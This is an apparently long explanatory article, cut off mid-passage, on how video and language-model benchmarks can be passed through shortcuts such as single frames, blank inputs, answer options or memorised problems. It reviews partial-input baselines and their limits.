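# What video benchmarks built to defeat single-frame shortcuts teach about evaluating reasoning in language models

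## How a video test can be passed without using the video

A video benchmark is a set of clips with known right answers, which researchers use to measure how well a computer model understands what happens in a video. A short clip might show a person jumping off a board, turning in the air and entering the water, and the model has to label the action as "diving". But a single frame already shows a swimming pool, and a model that has learned to associate pools with diving can give the right label without any information about the jump. Buch, Eyzaguirre and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the "Video" in Video-Language Understanding*, cite the pool as a typical example of what early work on action datasets found, which is that many of them did not require any understanding of time.

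Language models pose the same difficulty. When one solves a logic puzzle, it may have worked through the puzzle or relied on some feature of the wording that happens to correlate with the right answer. Video researchers have spent about ten years building ways to tell such cases apart. Their experience is useful partly because it is fairly easy to see what a model could have ignored in a video test.

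### What the tests ask and what a model receives

The diving item is an example of action recognition, where a model gets a clip and picks one label from a fixed list. Newer benchmarks often use multiple-choice video question answering, where the model gets a clip, a question such as "Why did the boy run back to the car?" and a few possible answers. A score on either task means little without the chance level, which is the score that random guessing would reach. Chance is about 1% with 101 labels and 20% with five options.

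NExT-QA is a five-option benchmark built to test understanding of causes and time order. Buch and colleagues gave an image model one frame from each video, and it scored 43.7%. If the model could answer some questions and guessed evenly at the rest, it could answer about 30% of the questions, since 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.20 = 0.44. It may have answered some of those from the wording of the questions and options alone.

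Most models tested on video benchmarks today are language models with a vision component attached. Software samples frames from the clip, a vision encoder turns each frame into lists of numbers, and another component converts those into tokens, the units in which a language model also receives words. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes an open model that receives a short text timestamp, such as "3.0 seconds", before each group of frames. The *Kwai Keye-VL-2.0 Technical Report* (2026) describes a system that encodes every sampled frame as an independent still image and also gives its time as text.

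According to Google's documentation, its Gemini models sample video at one frame per second by default and use 66 or 258 tokens per frame, depending on the resolution. Google warns that fast action may lose detail. At that rate a seven-second clip becomes about seven stills, and a dive, which takes a second or two from board to water, appears in one or two of them. Some newer Gemini models also have an "agentic" mode, in which the model selects which parts of the video to load and the frame rate. Even then, the model gets information about movement mainly from differences between stills.

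### UCF101 and Kinetics

Researchers first noticed the problem on two datasets. One was *UCF101* (Soomro, Zamir and Shah, 2012), which contains 13,320 YouTube clips of 101 actions, with an average length of 7.21 seconds. A pool in the frame narrows the choice to a few labels, including "Diving", "Breaststroke" and "Front Crawl", and something else in the frame, such as a springboard, has to distinguish between them. The paper's baseline classifier reached 44.5% accuracy overall and 50.54% on sports. The paper attributes the better result on sports to distinctive movements and less cluttered backgrounds. Another possible explanation is that sports take place in recognizable venues.

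In *Human Action Recognition without Human*, He, Shirakabe and colleagues (2016) tested how well a classifier could recognize actions from the background alone. They blacked out the middle of the picture, where the person usually is. The classifier scored 47.42% on UCF101, compared with 56.91% in their "with human" setting, according to the survey *cvpaper.challenge in 2016* (2017). This is a crude way to remove a person, and some arms and legs must have remained visible at the edges.

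Choi, Gao and colleagues (2019), in *Why Can't I Dance in the Mall?*, came at the question from the other side. They took a network that other researchers had trained to name places and added a simple linear classifier on top, which learned to name UCF101 actions from the place features. It reached 59.7%, where chance is 1.0%. Choi and colleagues define the scene bias of a dataset as the logarithm of that ratio:

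$$B_{\text{scene}} = \log\frac{\text{accuracy from scene features}}{\text{chance accuracy}} = \log\frac{59.7}{1.0} = 4.09$$

A dataset would have a bias of zero if its scenes contained no clues to the correct labels. The place network's input included the people in the frame, so they may account for part of the 59.7%. Even so, these two experiments make it hard to believe that a model needs much information about movement to get a decent score on UCF101.

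*The Kinetics Human Action Video Dataset* (Kay, Carreira and colleagues, 2017) introduced a far larger dataset of 306,245 clips covering 400 actions, each clip about ten seconds long and from a different YouTube video. To find the action inside a long video, Kay and colleagues ran image classifiers over individual frames and cut out the ten seconds around the frames that scored highest. Each candidate clip therefore contained a frame that an image classifier had already matched to the action. They considered whether this would make the clips look too alike and thought it wouldn't, because the hundreds of other frames vary freely, but that doesn't address whether a single frame is enough to identify the action.

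Kay and colleagues' first results fit the suspicion. A network that classified 25 frames separately and averaged its predictions scored 56.0%. Adding a second network that received only optical flow, a map of how the pixels move, raised the score to just 61.0%. The networks' relative accuracy varied widely between actions. The flow network was 5.3 times as accurate as the still-image network on "rock scissors paper", but far less accurate on "making a sandwich". Kay and colleagues also point out that a model that only pools separate frames cannot tell opening a door from closing it.

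Huang, Ramanathan and colleagues (2018), in *What Makes a Video a Video*, later found that a model can recognize about 40% of UCF101 classes and 35% of Kinetics classes almost as well without motion. Newer datasets such as Something-Something focus more on actions that can be told apart only by their movement. But the 2026 position paper *Position: Video LLMs Must Not Ignore the Pixel Dynamics in Plain Sight* argues that models can still solve current video benchmarks without reliably perceiving motion, and names "static-cue dominance" as one of two recurring failures.

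### Static cues, shortcuts and partial inputs

A static cue is information visible in a single frame. In a clip of a dive, the pool is a static cue, and so is a body upside down above the water, which is part of the dive itself. A shortcut is a way to the right answer that does not use the ability the test is meant to measure, so whether a static cue offers a shortcut depends on the purpose of the test. Someone sorting holiday videos has no reason to object to a model that relies on the pool. Background is real evidence of what people are doing. *Seeing Beyond the Scene* (Zhou, Chung and Russakovsky, 2025) removed it entirely from the clips, and a classifier's accuracy on 50 Kinetics actions fell from 49.93% to 23.46%. Relying on background is a fault only in a test of whether a model follows movement.

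*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under harder conditions. In its toy example, a network learns to sort pictures of stars and moons. During training, the stars always appear at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network can fit these pictures equally well by using shape, position or the number of white pixels, which is lower for moons because they are smaller. All three rules also score the same on test pictures that follow the same pattern. When the experimenters moved the shapes, the network's accuracy fell to chance, so it had been using position.

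The standard way to look for shortcuts is to measure a partial-input baseline, the score a model reaches without part of the input the task supposedly needs. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber, 2019) describes the procedure. Experimenters choose which part of the input to keep, remove the rest from every training and test example, train a new model from scratch on the reduced training set, and test it on the reduced test set. With today's large models, they often skip the training and give an existing model the reduced test examples, as in the single-frame test on NExT-QA.

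A high score from a model that sees only part of the input shows that a dataset is what Feng and colleagues call "cheatable", but a low score does not show that the dataset is free of shortcuts. They demonstrated this on natural language inference, where a model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. They planted a code word in each sentence so that the two words together gave the label but neither did alone. Models that saw only one sentence could only guess at the code, but a model that saw both could read off every answer without understanding either sentence.

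### What a benchmark requires and what a model uses

Whether a benchmark item can be solved without the ability it is meant to test is a separate question from whether a particular model solved it that way. The invented cases below keep the two questions apart, using the ability to follow time order as the example.

| | A model that uses time order | A model that does not |
|---|---|---|
| **Item requires time order:** two clips contain the same frames of a door, and one runs backwards, so the door opens in one and closes in the other | Right on both clips | Same answer to both clips, so right on one of them |
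| **Item does not require time order:** a diving clip with the pool in every frame | Right, because it follows the jump | Right, because it recognises the pool |

Both models get full marks on the diving clip, so we can't tell from the score how either one reached its answer. A partial-input baseline doesn't settle this either, because a successful one "shows that a cue exists, not that models use it" (*Auditing Failure Attribution*, 2026). Geirhos and colleagues similarly distinguish shortcut opportunities, which lie in the data, from the decision rule a network learns.

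To learn whether a model uses a cue or the evidence, an experimenter has to make the two point to different answers. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, took language inference examples that a model could label correctly from part of the input, and edited the remaining context so that the correct label changed. Models trained on the full input mostly changed their labels to match, which shows they had learned to use the context even though the dataset did not require it.

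*Learning De-biased Representations with Biased Representations* (2019) gives the example of a model that predicts "swimming" when somebody plays football beside a pool. Zhou and colleagues measured this kind of error with clips that place a person from one video on the background of another, such as someone eating ice cream on a basketball court. The model chose among five options, including the person's real action and an action that suited the background. InternVL3-78B, a large open model, picked the person's action 45.73% of the time and the background's 48.39%. Both figures are far above the 20% expected from guessing, so its answers evidently depend on both the person and the background, with no firm preference for the person. It chose the person's action more often when shown more frames.

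The door example has real counterparts too. In *What's the Catch?*, Hradil and Sánchez Villegas (2026) swapped two neighbouring frames in short image sequences, some of them from competitive diving, and asked models whether anything was out of order. Five small open models scored at most 57.4%, where guessing gives 50%. People scored between 75.0% and 91.7%, depending on the dataset. The best of these models almost always noticed when random noise replaced a whole frame, so it was taking in the images. These results cover small models under one main set-up and may not hold for the largest ones.

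### What it would mean for a language model to reason

A chain of thought is the intermediate text a language model writes before its final answer. A reasoning model is a language model trained to write a long chain of thought before answering. The Qwen3-VL developers, for instance, released "thinking" and "non-thinking" variants of the same models, and their training included worked examples with long chains of thought. A chain of thought can read like a proof even when the final answer doesn't depend on it, so calling a model a reasoning model doesn't establish how it produces its answers.

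Planning means choosing a sequence of actions by considering where they lead before acting. Suppose a model has to get a parcel out of a locked room, and it fetches the key first. It has planned if it did so because the door would otherwise stop it, but not if it did so because stories about locked doors usually go that way.

"Genuinely reasons" is too vague to test. A testable definition is that a model reasons about a kind of problem if its answers depend on the relevant facts, change correctly when those facts change, and remain correct on problems it cannot have memorised. Suppose a puzzle says that Anna is older than Ben and Ben is older than Chloe, then asks who is oldest. If a model answers "Anna" just as reliably when the first fact is removed, it is not relying on the facts to answer, and perhaps has a habit of choosing the name that comes first in the alphabet. A second check is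 to change the first fact so that Ben is older than Anna, which should change the answer to "Ben". This check is needed because removing a fact can disrupt a model's answers even if the model never used that fact properly.

Memorisation has to be tested for separately. Geirhos and colleagues describe a student, Bob, who learns a book chapter on Hannibal by rote and outscores Alice, who cares about the subject, on a multiple-choice exam. Only a question from outside the chapter would reveal Bob's rote learning. A language model's equivalent of the chapter is an enormous body of training text, so the safest questions are ones that people wrote after the training ended, or that a program generates in more variants than any model could store.

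This definition concerns behaviour, so it does not require a model to be conscious or to approach the puzzle as a person would. A ten-line sorting program would meet it on the age puzzle, and should, because the program works out the answer from the facts.

Video researchers can destroy the time order of a clip while leaving every pixel of every frame intact. Nobody knows how to remove only the reasoning from a text problem in the same way. Deleting a premise may make the puzzle impossible even for a perfect reasoner, while shuffling the premises should usually leave a perfect reasoner's answer unchanged. If the chain of thought is deleted, the model may still do the same work internally.

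## Testing video models with one frame or none

The quickest way to test whether a model needs the whole video is to give it a single frame and measure how much accuracy it loses. However, Huang and colleagues showed in 2018 that most of a large loss can have causes other than the model's reliance on movement.

They tested C3D, a network that classifies 16-frame clips. It can't take a single frame, so in the crudest version of the test they copied one frame 16 times. Accuracy fell from 79% to 54% on UCF101 and from 47% to 31% on Kinetics. But copying the frame changed more than the movement. C3D was trained on clips with movement, so a frozen clip was unlike its training data. The copied frame could also be a poor one, such as a frame from a skating clip in which the skater is out of the picture.

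### Putting generic motion back

Huang and colleagues built a device for each of these problems. For the unfamiliar input they used a generator, a second network that expands one frame into a 16-frame clip. They trained it in three steps:

1. They gave the generator one frame from a real clip, and it produced a full clip.
2. They ran the real clip and the generated clip through C3D.
3. They compared C3D's internal activations for the two clips, at several layers, and adjusted the generator to bring them closer together.

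The generator never received the action labels. During the test it had only the one frame, so it could add movement typical of such a picture, but not the movement that actually took place. A generator trained to reproduce the pixels of the missing frames helped less. C3D discards much of the pixel detail, so its activations are an easier target than the pixels.

For the badly chosen frames they used a selector. It takes each candidate frame $X_i$ in turn, has the generator expand it, and runs the result through C3D, which gives a probability $f_c(X_i)$ for every action $c$. The selector then keeps the frame that led to the most confident prediction:

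$$i^{*} = \arg\max_i \; \max_c \; f_c(X_i)$$

The selector scores each frame separately and picks the one with the highest score. The order of the frames doesn't affect its choice, so it can't pass on any information about movement. In one ice-skating clip from Kinetics, it did not pick the middle frames that showed an empty rink.

The generator recovered about 16 points on UCF101 and 6 on Kinetics, and the selector added about 4 on each. The remaining gap between one frame and the full clip was 6 points on UCF101 and 5 on Kinetics. These gaps are upper bounds on what C3D gained from the real movement, because a better generator or selector might have narrowed them further. The crude test had given a figure of 25 points for UCF101, about four times as high, which shows that a crude ablation can overstate the ability it is supposed to measure.

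C3D did need the real movement to recognize some actions, most clearly push-ups and juggling, even though the two devices had already raised accuracy on them by 25 and 17 points. It needed the movement least for actions such as walking a dog and playing paintball. Huang and colleagues concluded that C3D had not learned to use motion for the classes where the gap disappeared. This slightly overstates the result, because the generated clips contain plausible movement that C3D may have used. The experiment shows that C3D could recognize those classes without the movement in the particular clip.

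Huang and colleagues also tried a selector that was given the correct label and picked any frame that C3D classified correctly. With this selector, one frame beat the full clip, by 11 points on Kinetics. The researchers saw nothing special about the chosen frames. A selector that has the correct label and can try many frames will sometimes find one that produces that label by luck, so this version isn't a fair baseline.

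### The problem of unfamiliar input

The same difficulty affects any experiment that removes part of an input. In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) blacked out small square patches of photographs and tested ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, on the results. Its predictions shifted towards a few unrelated labels, including "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton", evidently because it was responding to the pattern of black squares. Its predictions changed quickly even when the missing patches had mattered little to the original prediction.

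A vision transformer receives an image as a set of tokens, one for each patch, so an experimenter can delete a patch's token without replacing it. Jain and colleagues found that a transformer tested this way often kept its original answer with large parts of the image gone, and that when its answer did change, the new one was usually related to the picture. This is encouraging for tests of current video models, which also use tokens. Their training usually includes still images too, so a single frame should be much closer to their training data than a frozen clip was to C3D's.

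Another remedy is to retrain the model on the reduced input. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) argues for this because, without retraining, the experimenter can't tell whether a drop in accuracy comes from the lost information or from artefacts of the removal. But retraining changes what the test measures. Retraining a model on single frames shows how well a model can do on that benchmark with single frames. It reveals little about how the original model used the video, which is why Huang and colleagues took such care to leave C3D unchanged.

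### Training on single frames

Retraining is the right way to find out what a benchmark requires. In *Revealing Single Frame Bias for Video-and-Language Learning*, Lei, Berg and Bansal (2022) trained a model called Singularity on one randomly chosen frame per video at each training step. They tested it on question answering and on retrieval, where a model has to search a large collection for the video that matches a written description.

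On the retrieval dataset DiDeMo, Singularity ranked the right video first for 53.9% of descriptions. The best earlier model in the comparison, CLIP4Clip, scored 42.8%, although it was pretrained on far more captioned images and then trained on 64 frames per video. On MSR-VTT, another retrieval dataset, Singularity scored 41.5% and CLIP4Clip scored 42.0%. In question answering, Singularity was 1.7 points ahead of the best earlier model on ActivityNet-QA and 0.8 points behind on MSRVTT-QA.

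In earlier research, models trained on single frames had done much worse than models trained on several. Lei and colleagues found that pre-training, the general training on captioned images and videos that comes before training on a particular task, removed much of this gap. Without it, their single-frame model trailed a four-frame version by 6.1 points on MSR-VTT retrieval, averaged over three measures. After pre-training on 17 million images and videos, it trailed by about 1 point. The dataset was the same in both cases, so testing it only with the weaker single-frame model would have understated how much of the task can be done from one frame.

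Singularity was single-frame only in training. At test time it received 12 frames, or 32 for the longest videos, with no information about their order. Its results therefore show that knowing the order of frames hardly helps on these benchmarks, but they don't show that one frame is enough to answer the questions.

Lei and colleagues then built a harder retrieval task from Something-Something, using descriptions that leave out the objects, such as "Throwing [something] in the air and catching it". Singularity, which did not receive the order of the frames, ranked a correct video first for 42.0% of these descriptions, compared with 77.0% for the four-frame version, which did. Singularity was still far above chance, since only 12 of the 2,088 videos fit each description and a random pick would be right about once in 174 tries.

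Success without video training does not always mean that a video benchmark is too easy, as Lydakis, Hermans and colleagues (2025) show in *How Important are Videos for Training Video LLMs?*. They took two video language models that had been trained only on text and images, and added a single training step on sequences made from still pictures so that the models would answer in the required format. On TVBench, a benchmark designed to require time order, these models scored 45.6% and 50.5%, where chance was 33.3%. The versions trained on real video scored 51.2% and 55.8%.

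Unlike Singularity, the image-trained models received the frames in order, and they lost 7 and 10 points when Lydakis and colleagues shuffled the frames. The models were apparently using time order without having trained on real video, perhaps because language models can already process sequences. Withholding video from a model's input can therefore show that a benchmark has a shortcut, but withholding it only from training cannot.

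### Choosing the most useful frame

Buch and colleagues tried to build the strongest possible single-frame baseline by reconsidering which frame the model is given. Researchers had usually taken the middle frame of the video or picked one at random. But many frames are blurred or show nothing useful, so a model can fail on one of them even when another frame from the same video would have been enough to answer the question.

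Their atemporal probe learns to choose. It works with CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, which turns pictures and text into lists of numbers that can be compared. The probe answers a question in four steps:

1. It samples a few frames from the video, up to 16 in the main test, and discards their order.
2. CLIP encodes each frame separately, giving the encodings $x_1, \dots, x_n$.
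3. A small network compares these encodings with one another and with the question, gives each a score, and selects the one with the highest score.
4. The selected encoding goes on unchanged, and the probe picks the answer whose text encoding is most similar to it.

The selection step can be written as

$$\text{ATP}: \{x_1, \dots, x_n\} \mapsto x_i$$

The curly brackets mark a set, which has no order. Buch and colleagues trained only the small selecting network, by rewarding choices that led to correct answers, and left CLIP unchanged. The selecting network has access to several frames while it chooses, but the answer must come from what CLIP extracted from one of them.

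On MSR-VTT-MC, where a model picks the right caption for a clip from five, the probe scored 93.2% and the best earlier video model scored 92.1%. CLIP scored 84.8% with a single unselected frame. Comparing only that score with the earlier video model's would have suggested that using the whole video added about seven points. The gap between the probe and the unselected frame was larger on How2QA, a set of questions about instructional videos. The probe scored 65.1% there, compared with 50.1% for the unselected frame and 60.9% for the best earlier video model. Many How2QA questions ask for a count, and often one frame shows all the objects at once, even though counting seems to require watching the whole video.

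On NExT-QA, whose questions cover causes and time order, the probe reached 49.2% and HGA, a video model that also uses motion features, reached 49.7%. HGA was 4 points ahead on questions about time, but the probe was 2 points ahead on questions about causes. A single frame from the right moment can make one option obvious, even when the question asks why something happened and seems to need the whole sequence of events.

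Buch and colleagues also used the probe to filter NExT-QA. They trained several probes, used their confidence and agreement to identify the easy questions, and set those aside. The probe and HGA had seemed equal on the full benchmark, but on the remaining hard questions the probe's accuracy fell to 20.2%, where chance is 20%, while HGA still scored 44.1%.

The 20.2% is unsurprising because Buch and colleagues had chosen the questions according to how the probes behaved. HGA's 44.1% is more informative because it shows that a different model could still answer many of these questions. However, HGA may not have done so by tracking events through time. Some questions may need only two frames, in any order, and others may have clues in their wording that HGA could learn but the probe, with its fixed text encoder, could not. As a partial check, Buch and colleagues labelled some questions by hand.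 Filtering kept most of those that needed the video and raised their proportion in the set.

These scores are dated, since current models are far stronger than CLIP or HGA, but the weak baseline is still in use. *Tracking the Truth* (2026) tests its new benchmark by giving several models only the centre frame of each video. They scored about 28–32%, close to chance, and the paper takes this as confirmation that single-frame shortcuts can't solve its questions. But the result only covers a frame chosen without regard to its content, the same baseline that Buch and colleagues had criticised four years earlier.

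*TimeBlind* (2026) uses a random frame, which is no better as a probe, but its results leave less room for doubt. GPT-5 fell from 46.3% on the full videos to 4.5% on one frame under paired scoring, which gives credit only when a model gets every item in a matched group right. Even a well-chosen frame would be unlikely to make up that difference. Stronger probes do generally find more shortcuts. *Video-Index* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) audited 78 benchmarks and found that scores from one frame were within five points of scores from the full video on 8 of them, while scores from separate captions of 32 frames were that close on 23.

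### From a black screen to the full video

A blind baseline goes one step further and removes the video altogether. Lee (2026), in *Accuracy Without Grounding*, a study from July 2026, tested twenty video language models by replacing every frame with a black image. For each question $q$, Lee defines the Visual Dependency Gap as

$$\text{VDG}(q) = \mathbf{1}[\text{correct with the video}] - \mathbf{1}[\text{correct with a black screen}]$$

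Each bracket equals 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A question therefore scores +1 if the model answers it correctly only with the video, and −1 if the model answers it correctly only with the black screen. The average over all questions is the accuracy with the video minus the accuracy with the black screen.

The main comparison used 600 four-option questions from the benchmark Video-MME. Nemotron Nano 12B scored 44.0% with the video and Llama 3.2 11B scored 42.7%, so a ranking by accuracy would place them next to each other. When a black screen replaced the video, Nemotron's score fell 2.5 points to 41.5%, while Llama's fell 10.5 points to 32.2%. The largest drop among the twenty models was 32.6 points.

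Lee also compared three of the models' answers with and without the video. On average, the models answered about 31% of the questions correctly only with the video, 30% correctly both with and without it, and 6% correctly only without it. They got 32% wrong both times. Lee's remark that about 70% of the questions are answerable regardless of the visual input counts the 32% that the models never got right. Some of the 30% must also be lucky guesses.

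Lee then added two conditions between the black screen and the full video, one with a single frame and one with all the sampled frames in random order. Lee ran this longer test only on the sixteen open-weight models, four of which are shown in the table.

| Accuracy on Video-MME questions (%) | Black screen | One frame, repeated | Shuffled frames | Original order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 33.3 | 42.5 | 57.2 | 63.0 |
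| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 37.7 | 48.2 | 62.5 | 70.3 |
| LLaVA-Video-7B | 35.1 | 44.3 | 62.8 | 63.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 40.7 | 48.8 | 52.2 | 51.4 |

For most of the sixteen models, the biggest gain came from replacing the single frame with shuffled frames. Putting the frames back in order added at most 7.8 points. Lee concludes that these models benefit mainly from "frame diversity", or having many different frames to draw on.

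That conclusion needs some care because the single-frame condition repeats one random frame in every position. Huang and colleagues had improved on this crude test eight years earlier. Part of the 14.7 points that Qwen2.5-VL-7B gained from the shuffled frames may come only from a better chance of including the one frame that mattered. On How2QA, choosing a good frame raised the atemporal probe's score by 15 points. We therefore can't tell from Lee's figures how many of the questions need information from several frames.

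The study has other limits. It sampled one frame every four seconds, up to 32 frames, so models saw only two frames of a ten-second clip. Lee tried higher rates on 100 questions about time, up to 24 frames per second with some models, and found no consistent rise in the gap. The largest models ran in a compressed form that seems to have damaged at least one of them. InternVL2-76B scored 35.7% on a black screen and 30.8% with the video. None of the twenty models was among the leading ones in 2026.

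Newer models may do much better than older ones without any video. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) tested four leading models from late 2025 on six image and video benchmarks, including Video-MME. They asked the usual questions but left out the images and videos without telling the models. On average, the models kept 70–80% of their normal accuracy. Guessing accounts for part of this, since a model that normally scores 80% on four-option questions would keep nearly a third of its score by guessing at random. Telling the models the benchmark's name also raised their scores, so some of the questions had probably leaked into the training data.

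Asadi and colleagues tested GPT-5.1 on three benchmarks with the images removed. Its accuracy was lower on all three when they told it the image was missing and asked it to guess. Without that warning, models often described a picture that did not exist and based their answers on the description. The usual blind baseline, which asks for a guess, is therefore also a weak test, because it can understate how well a model scores without the image.

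A black screen may have a similar effect to the warning, because it makes clear that there is nothing to see. In Lee's study, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite scored 23.7% on black frames, slightly below chance, and had the second-largest gap of the twenty models. Nobody has shown that it would score higher with no frames. If it did, its gap would shrink even though its use of the video had not changed.

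## Hiding part of the problem from a language model

Removing a sentence, the question or the end of a problem from a text is equivalent to removing frames from a video. Language researchers were already doing this in 2018, the year of Huang and colleagues' single-frame experiments. This work started with natural language inference, where a model labels how a hypothesis relates to a premise.

### Guessing the label from one sentence

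Crowd workers wrote the hypotheses in SNLI, a dataset of about 570,000 sentence pairs. Each worker received a photo caption as the premise and wrote one sentence that was definitely true, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. For *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (2018), Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues trained a classifier on the hypotheses alone. It labelled 69.0% of the test examples correctly, compared with 34.3% for always choosing the most common label. It also beat that baseline on five of the nine other datasets they tried.

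Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, found a similar result and traced it to the workers' habits. Workers could quickly write a false sentence about a photo of a dog by mentioning a cat or saying that everybody was sleeping. For a true sentence, they often replaced "dog" with "animal" or "beach" with "outdoors". The instructions probably encouraged this, because their sample true sentence for two dogs running through a field was that there are animals outdoors.

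Deleting the easy examples doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Gururangan and colleagues point out that removing every contradiction that contains the word "no" makes "no" a sign that the label is *not* contradiction.

### Answering without the question

Large language models let experimenters run such baselines without training a new model. Li, Kuncoro and colleagues (2021), in *A Systematic Investigation of Commonsense Knowledge in Large Language Models*, tested Gopher, a DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters. They scored each answer option $y$ by the average log-probability that Gopher gave to its tokens after the question $x$, and took the option with the highest score:

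$$s(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{i} \log p(y_i \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{i-1})$$

The baseline left out $x$, so Gopher picked the option that was most probable as text. On HellaSwag, where a model chooses the best of four endings to a short description, Gopher scored 57.0% without the description and 79.1% with it. On PIQA, which offers two ways of doing a household task, it scored 73.2% without the task and 80.5% with it. Chance on PIQA is 50%, so the options alone accounted for 23.2 of Gopher's 30.5 points above chance.

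Some of those 23 points may not come from flaws in the data. PIQA tests knowledge of everyday physics, and a physically absurd option is a bad answer to almost any question. The score on a choices-only baseline, where the model sees the answer options but not the question, therefore reflects both giveaways in the wording and knowledge the model can apply without the question.

Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024), in *Artifacts or Abduction*, tried to separate the possible explanations. They gave four open models only the options and asked for the letter of the right one. The models beat a baseline that always picks the most common letter in 11 of 12 combinations of model and benchmark. The researchers then ran three further tests:

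- **Memory.** They gave the models the question with four copies of the right answer, with four blanks, or with no options at all. Only a model that remembered the letter could beat the baseline, and the models almost never did. A model that remembered the wording of the answer but not its letter would have escaped this test.
- **Single options.** They asked the models to judge each option separately. On ARC, a set of school science questions, and MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, the models did worse this way, so they had apparently gained something from comparing the options.
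- **Guessing the question.** They asked the models to work out what the question might have been and then answer it. This scored about as well as the plain choices-only prompt. In 43 cases on ARC, one model reached the right answer through a guessed question that one of the options could answer, and 42% of those guesses matched the real question in meaning.

### What reasoning models do with the options

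A year later, *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (Balepur, Desai and Rudinger, 2025) repeated the experiment with twelve stronger models on ARC, MMLU and SuperGPQA, a set of graduate-level questions. Without the questions, GPT-5 scored 55.7% on ARC, where chance is 25%. If it guessed at random whenever the options didn't help, it could answer about 41% of the questions from the options alone.

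Writing a chain of thought made models only modestly better at exploiting the answer options. It significantly raised accuracy on complete questions in most of the 36 combinations of model and benchmark, but it raised choices-only accuracy in only 15. When the researchers increased GPT-5 Mini's reasoning effort, it wrote much longer chains, and its choices-only accuracy rose only slightly. The GPT-5 Mini result is weaker evidence than it looks, because longer chains didn't significantly help on the complete questions either.

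The chains of thought also offered some evidence of how the models chose. The researchers read 180 that three models wrote for ARC and sorted the strategies into five kinds: recalling facts about the options, eliminating false ones, noticing patterns among them, guessing the question, and relying on shallow cues, as when a model picked 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number. Chains that used shallow cues were more likely to end in a wrong answer on ARC, but no strategy predicted success or failure on MMLU.

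When a model tried to guess the question on ARC, its guess matched the real one 83% of the time if it got the answer right, but only 9% of the time if it got the answer wrong. The figures for MMLU were 77% and 13%. Quirks of wording seem unlikely to explain so many correct guesses. But the model might have remembered the questions, since both benchmarks had been public for years. Balepur and colleagues could not rule this out, although no guess repeated a question word for word. The reasoning chains may also leave out part of what determined the answer, though they passed some basic checks. For example, GPT-5 could predict a model's choice from its chain more than 90% of the time.

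One of their examples doesn't depend on the chain of thought being an accurate account of how the model chose its answer. The question asked what could best demonstrate an exothermic reaction, and the options were a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. Without seeing the question, Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly chose the engine because it was the only option that didn't belong in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, which is also a correct answer, the model switched to the glass bottle, so it had evidently been looking for the odd one out.

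*BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) turned this distinction into an automatic test. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4.5 Sonnet each answer from the options alone and then guess the question. The test counts an item as having a shortcut only if the models find the right answer and their guessed question doesn't match the real one. If the options are styrofoam plates, motor oil, medicine and a soda can, a model that picks the can because it is the only drink has used a shortcut, while one that works out that the question is probably about recycling has used the knowledge the question was meant to test.

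In an audit of twelve benchmarks, the highest reported share of items with shortcuts was 21%. That figure is approximate because GPT-5, which judged whether the questions matched, agreed with a human annotator on only 82% of a validation sample. A judge that called every item sound would have agreed on 64%. Guessing the question may be good reasoning, but an item that a model can answer this way still doesn't require the model to read the question.

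### Cutting a problem short

A different test is needed for remembered questions, and the simplest is to give the model only the start of a problem and let it continue. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) did this in *Reasoning or Memorization?* with MATH-500, a set of 500 competition-style mathematics problems. One problem begins "For how many positive integers n > 1 is". Many problems could start that way, yet Qwen2.5-7B completed the exact original, which asks for how many such n $2^{24}$ is a perfect $n$th power, and gave the correct answer, 7. Llama3.1-8B made up a different problem.

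The researchers measured how often a model reproduced the missing text exactly and how often its continuation contained the right answer. The figures below are for when the model saw the first 60% of each problem. The problems in the LiveMathBench benchmark came out after the Qwen model.

| | Exact text, MATH-500 | Right answer, MATH-500 | Exact text, LiveMathBench | Right answer, LiveMathBench |
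|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 54.6% | 53.6% | 0.0% | 2.0% |
| Llama3.1-8B | 3.8% | 2.4% | 0.0% | 1.0% |

The comparison with new problems matters because some endings are easy to predict. Given the first 80% of each problem, both models completed the rest exactly for 5% of LiveMathBench problems, which they can't have memorised. Qwen did so for 65.8% of MATH-500 problems, and the difference is very hard to explain unless many of them were in its training data.

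It is less clear that Qwen had memorised the *answers*. A model that recalls the rest of a problem may then solve it, and in the example above, Qwen wrote out a full solution after completing the question. The 53.6% is therefore little evidence of memorisation beyond what the 54.6% already provides.

Wu and colleagues had another reason to suspect that the models were remembering answers. Other researchers had found that Qwen models improved on MATH-500 after reinforcement learning with random rewards, which don't depend on whether an answer is correct. Wu and colleagues reproduced this, then repeated the training on new, randomly generated arithmetic problems. On these problems, only correct rewards led to steady improvement. They concluded that the random rewards had helped the model retrieve solutions it had already memorised. This explanation fits their results, but long arithmetic expressions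 differ from competition problems in other ways besides being new, and the reward formula was different too.

The test can also miss memorisation, because a model may have learned a problem from a translation or paraphrase and be unable to reproduce the original wording. A low completion rate is therefore only weak evidence that a problem is new to the model.

### Removing the options

If the options give answers away, a benchmark can leave them out. The difficulty is marking the results, because a correct answer can take many forms. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, propose a procedure in two steps:

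1. The model being tested gets the question without the options and writes an answer.
2. A second model gets the question, that answer and the official answer, and decides whether the two answers mean the same thing.

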